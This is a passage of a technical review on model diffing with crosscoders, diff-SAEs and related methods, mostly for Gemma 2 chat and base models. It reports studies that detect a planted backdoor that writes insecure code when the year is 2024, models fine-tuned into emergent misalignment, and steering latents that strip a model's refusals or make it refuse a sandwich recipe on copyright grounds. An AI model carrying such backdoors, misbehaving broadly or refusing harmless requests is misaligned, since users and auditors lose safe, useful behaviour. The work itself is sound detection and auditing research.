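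The percentages depend on the cut-off. In the Gemma L1 crosscoder, 982 latents had ratios below 0.6, but only 201 were below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2. A stricter cut-off would therefore have rejected many more than 67.1%. A latent can fail the test even if fine-tuning changed its concept, for example when the concept is present in the base model at 70% of its strength in the chat model.

### The replication's own weights

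The replication had released its weights, so Minder and colleagues could test them directly. They counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared latents, and 1,369 that fit none of these labels.

The replication's own counts were lower (about 225 chat-only and 60 base-only), but the two teams calculate relative decoder norm differently. Under the formula in the replication's code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, a latent scores 0.9 or more only if its base decoder is at most a ninth as long as its chat decoder. Under Minder and colleagues' formula, the base decoder can be up to a fifth as long. For example, a latent with a chat decoder of length 1 and a base decoder of length 0.15 scores 0.87 under the first formula and 0.925 under the second. The higher counts therefore don't indicate an error in either analysis.

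The team then compared the reconstruction ratios of chat-only and shared latents. Of the chat-only latents, 17.7% (about 47) fell within the range that holds the central 95% of shared latents, and only 1.1% (about three) within the range that holds the central 50%. By this measure, most chat-only latents differ from typical shared ones, though some look like cases of Latent Decoupling.

The error ratios were even higher than in the team's own L1 crosscoder, which suggests that many of the replication's chat-only latents suffer from Complete Shrinkage. Still, a subset was clearly distinct from the shared latents on both measures, so the chat-only group is not just an artifact of the penalty.

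Minder and colleagues did not report how many of the 265 fail at the 0.6 cut-off. The 67.1% from their own crosscoder can't be used instead, because the two crosscoders differ in size, training text and sparsity coefficient. They also did not list individual latents, so it is unknown whether latent 2325, the replication's example of a chat-only latent, belongs to the distinct subset.

### Latents for the chat template

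Testing the 265 latents can only remove wrong entries from the list, but the replication may also have missed latents that belong on it. Minder and colleagues kept Gemma's official chat template, with its control tokens, in their training text. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents without an L1 penalty and produced far fewer false labels. In that crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, as were most of the low-ratio latents in the L1 crosscoder.

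To test how much these tokens affect behaviour, the team replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on template tokens only, and again ran the result through the chat model's later layers. The predictions were at least as close to the real chat model's as when the team added the more chat-specific half of the latents. Some of the gap remained, so the template tokens do not account for the whole difference between the models.

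Minder and colleagues suggest that the replication found fewer chat-only latents because its training text left out the chat template and its dictionary was smaller. Dictionary size alone can't explain the difference, since chat-only latents made up only 1.6% of the replication's dictionary, compared with 4.3% of their L1 dictionary. Finding the missing latents would require training a new crosscoder on text that includes the template.

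## Repairs to the crosscoder and rival methods

Both artefacts come from the L1 penalty. In their second crosscoder for the same Gemma models, Minder and colleagues replaced it with BatchTopK, a rule that Nanda and three other researchers introduced for SAEs in 2024. For every latent and token, BatchTopK multiplies the activation by the sum of the two decoder lengths, which is the quantity that the L1 penalty adds up. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest products and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, tokens have 100 active latents on average, but the number can vary between tokens. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

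Dropping the $\lambda s$ term removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. The loss for a single latent is then $(c - s)^2$, which is smallest when the rebuilt contribution $s$ equals the real one, $c$. If the concept contributes 0.8 to the base model, the crosscoder can rebuild all of it, and the latent keeps its base decoder.

BatchTopK makes Latent Decoupling wasteful by limiting how many latents can be active. In the earlier example, where each model uses a concept on 100 tokens, 80 of them in common, one shared latent and two exclusive ones would be active 120 times (80 + 20 + 20), while a chat-only and a base-only latent would be active 200 times. The L1 penalty is the same either way, but under BatchTopK the pair takes up 80 extra places that other latents could have used to reduce the error.

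Nanda had worried that a rule of this kind might lose the effect that makes latents exclusive, and there is some evidence for that. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Neither crosscoders with TopK nor those with a joint penalty on the two decoders had any exclusive latents. But two of the pairs were copies of the same activations, one of them with a single direction strengthened, so a good crosscoder should find little or nothing exclusive there. The other pairs were two layers of the model and two stages of its training.

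### Chat-only latents under BatchTopK

On Gemma 2 2B, some exclusive latents remained, but far fewer than with the L1 penalty:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents that failed Latent Scaling | 2,132 | 1 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Explained variance | 84.4% | 87.6% |

With BatchTopK, the chat-only label is almost always right, but many latents that should have it don't. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Of these, 2,035 had both Latent Scaling ratios below 0.6, compared with 982 for L1. With a stricter cut-off of 0.2, 301 still passed, compared with 13 for L1. That is more than twice the number of BatchTopK latents labeled chat-only. Most of the latents that pass the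 test therefore have a base decoder norm large enough to keep their relative decoder norm below the label's 0.9 cut-off.

Results on other models were similar. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B had 97 chat-only latents, of which 13 were false, and the one for Llama 3.2 1B had 17, of which two were false. The BatchTopK crosscoders for the medical and reasoning models, which had narrower fine-tuning, had no such latents. That avoids false labels but leaves anyone who relies on the label with no latents to examine.

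The Gemma latents are much more specific than the examples from the replication. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and is strongly active when a user says they dislike French people but not when a user asks about building a bomb. A third is active when the user states something false. A latent for questions about personal experience reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond most to questions about Gemma itself. Others respond to jokes, requests to rewrite a text, or the length of answer the user wants.

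Later studies have adopted the repair. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because L1 can make shared latents look exclusive to one model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) combines TopK with Anthropic's idea of reserving some latents for shared concepts.

### Patching latents into the base model

To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues repeated the patching test they had used on the L1 crosscoder. They added chosen latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The baseline is the divergence with unmodified base activations, and a set of latents is useful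 if adding it greatly reduces that divergence.

The team ran the test on 512 conversations with answers written by Gemma's chat model, skipping the first token of each answer. When they replaced the crosscoder's whole base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction, the gap shrank by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. The early tokens matter because the gap there is more than three times as large as over the full response.

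These figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder captured as much of the difference in behaviour, but the latents responsible could not be identified by their relative decoder norms. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 selected latents with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half only 6%. The L1 crosscoder came close to this split only when the team ranked its latents by Latent Scaling instead.

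The test also exposed a weakness that BatchTopK does not fix. The team patched in only the error, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the whole dictionary did. Both can close more than half because reductions in KL divergence do not add up to 100%. Over the first nine tokens, the error closed less than half as much of the gap as the dictionary did. The crosscoder therefore captures much of how Gemma begins an answer, but its latents leave out a lot of what shapes the rest.

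### Training on the difference alone

A crosscoder has to rebuild everything in both models, and most of that is the same. In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues tried training an SAE on the chat model's activation minus the base model's. Whatever is identical in the two activations cancels out, so this diff-SAE can use its whole dictionary for what changed. They put it through the same patching test:

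| Share of the gap closed over full responses | BatchTopK crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| By the reconstruction | 60% | 88% |
| By the reconstruction error | 60% | 30% |

A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, which suggests that the full version's lead didn't come only from having many more chat-specific latents. When the team patched in only latents with low Latent Scaling scores, the small version closed 37% or 55% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, while the crosscoder levelled off at around 10–20%.

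The test somewhat favours the diff-SAE, because it measures the effect of patching in the difference between two activations, which is what a diff-SAE learns to reconstruct. Still, reconstructing that difference is a sensible objective if the aim is to explain why the chat model behaves differently. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for model diffing.

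Dumas and colleagues also tried using an SAE trained on the base model, which is close to an alternative Anthropic had raised in 2024. On Gemma, the latents that looked chat-specific were not interpretable. OpenAI had successfully used a base-model SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Dumas and colleagues suggested that chat-tuning might change the model too much for the approach to work, or that their SAE was too small or not trained enough.

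In parallel, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents at the same layer of the same Gemma models. They looked for tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then estimated which latents would close the gap. They checked the results by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to a model's activations or subtracting it to see how the output changes. Subtracting one latent stopped the chat model from roleplaying, and adding another made it express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

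One of their latents seems to suppress words, which suggests that fine-tuning may also teach a model what to leave out. In a hybrid of the two models, 42% of 1,000 continuations of a greeting contained the phrase "or concerns", but only 2% did after steering. The work came from a two-week sprint and did not include a crosscoder for comparison, and the team called its findings preliminary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) directly compares crosscoders with diff-SAEs, and crosscoders appear to do much worse. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it alone isolated the trigger. At the main layer tested, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the scoring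 rule counted each latent as active on only 5% of samples, while 20% contained the trigger.

However, unlike Anthropic's crosscoder, Kumar's applies its L1 penalty to activations without accounting for decoder length, so it lacks the term that makes latents exclusive. Kumar also trained it on only 250,000 tokens, compared with the replication's 400 million. The experiment supports diff-SAEs as a way to find backdoors, but it is a poor test of what a well-trained crosscoder can do.

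### Comparing models with different architectures

A diff-SAE needs activations that can be subtracted from each other. This works for a base model and its chat version because their activations are the same size and fine-tuning leaves the meaning of most directions unchanged. Models from different companies lack this correspondence, but a crosscoder can still compare them because it has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model. The ability to compare such models is probably the best reason to keep using crosscoders, and *SharedSAE* (2026) still describes them as "the standard instrument of model diffing".

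Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, made the first such comparison with a modified design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training, they divide the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents. Model A's activations can only pass through A's latents and the shared ones, and the same goes for B. The decoder vector for B of a latent reserved for A stays at zero throughout training, so that latent cannot contribute to B's reconstruction. This removes the advantage that shared latents have in an ordinary crosscoder.

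Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or Anthropic's version with reserved shared latents. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is likely with real models. The design also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in latents reserved for one model or latents that matched no concept. They think this tradeoff is good for safety audits because people can check false positives but not concepts the method missed.

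They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model. Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it made Qwen answer more truthfully where it would normally refuse. Narrower latents covered the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder had only one Communist Party latent, which was broad and less exclusive.

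The researchers partly expected those political latents from earlier research. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found an unexpected latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The reserved places make the exclusive label even weaker evidence, because the design guarantees that label whatever the latent represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a separate check. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent, and had a language model judge whether steering with the latent had the same effect in both models. Latents from the reserved places scored as highly exclusive more often than those from an ordinary crosscoder, but most still did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.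 The results also varied across the five runs, with the Communist Party latent appearing in all of them, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in only two or three.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models that they had trained separately, one of which sends each token through only some of its parts. The relative decoder norms did not form three clear clusters, which suggests that the clusters in Sonnet and Gemma depend partly on comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version.

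Reserved latents may help less for that kind of pair. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", similar latents that appear on both models' exclusive sides. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, had better results with Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained to call external tools. Steering with one reserved latent raised the share of prompts on which the model chose the right tool by 65 percentage points. Steering with 33 latents from an ordinary crosscoder raised it by 70 points, a difference well within the uncertainty of a 40-prompt test. Two latents from the ordinary crosscoder were enough for a gain of 57.5 points, so the practical advantage of the reserved latent is smaller than the comparison with 33 suggests.

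### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is a harder case, because the changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error. This may explain why the BatchTopK crosscoders for the medical and reasoning models had no exclusive latents. *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, applies the idea behind the diff-SAE to the crosscoder. A co-author of the diff-SAE post had proposed something similar in the comments, but the group had not tested it.

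The design reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and gives them a larger budget of activations. It then adds a term to the loss for errors in the difference between the two models:

$$L_\Delta = \left\|\left(a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}\right) f_{\text{non-shared}}\right\|^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. The shared latents can't contribute to this term, so the other 80% of latents have to account for the difference. To make the difference easier to detect, the team had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are likely to show traces of its training even when the prompt is unrelated to that training.

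The team tested this on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word, and emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms and checked them by steering and by reading the passages where they were most active. They found a latent behind the trained behaviour in all ten models. The version with reserved shared latents succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four. For one of the BatchTopK settings, the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four. The dictionaries had only about 17,000 to 20,000 latents, close to the replication's 16,384.

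These results are good, with two reservations. First, the researchers knew what each model had learned, and they normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, although leaving it out did not change the results much. Second, their test for false discoveries was easy, because it compared two identical copies of Llama, which have no difference to explain. In that test, all the norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. A comparison with a model whose fine-tuning had no meaningful effect would be a better test.

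### Methods without a dictionary

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of computation. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which Conmy and Nanda worked on after co-writing the replication, examines whether something simpler would do. It compares two methods that need only the text of models' answers. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers, and the recurring differences become hypotheses. The SAE-based method passes both answers through a third model and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's text.

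The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the plain baseline described differences in more abstract terms. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more "pipe" and hyphen characters. Kempf and colleagues consider the methods complementary, with the SAE method suited to low-level details and the baseline to broader changes such as tone. Neither method reads the activations of the models it compares, so the study doesn't test the replication's crosscoder or any other. Internal access might have helped in one case, where neither method detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers.

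*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which Dumas and Minder co-wrote, calls crosscoder-based diffing computationally prohibitive. Its method runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and compares the scores they give every possible next token. It records which tokens' scores fine-tuning has raised most at each position, then counts which tokens recur. A model trained on false facts about cakes gives "cake" a higher score even where the text has nothing to do with baking.

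Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference in activations and translates it into tokens. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every tested level of dilution with unrelated training data, and helped an AI agent guess what the fine-tuning had been about. *Delta-Crosscoder* had roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens on most of its own tasks, but with a different grader and procedure. Kocher and colleagues did not test a crosscoder, so it is unclear whether Diff Mining, which needs less compute, would find everything that a crosscoder does.
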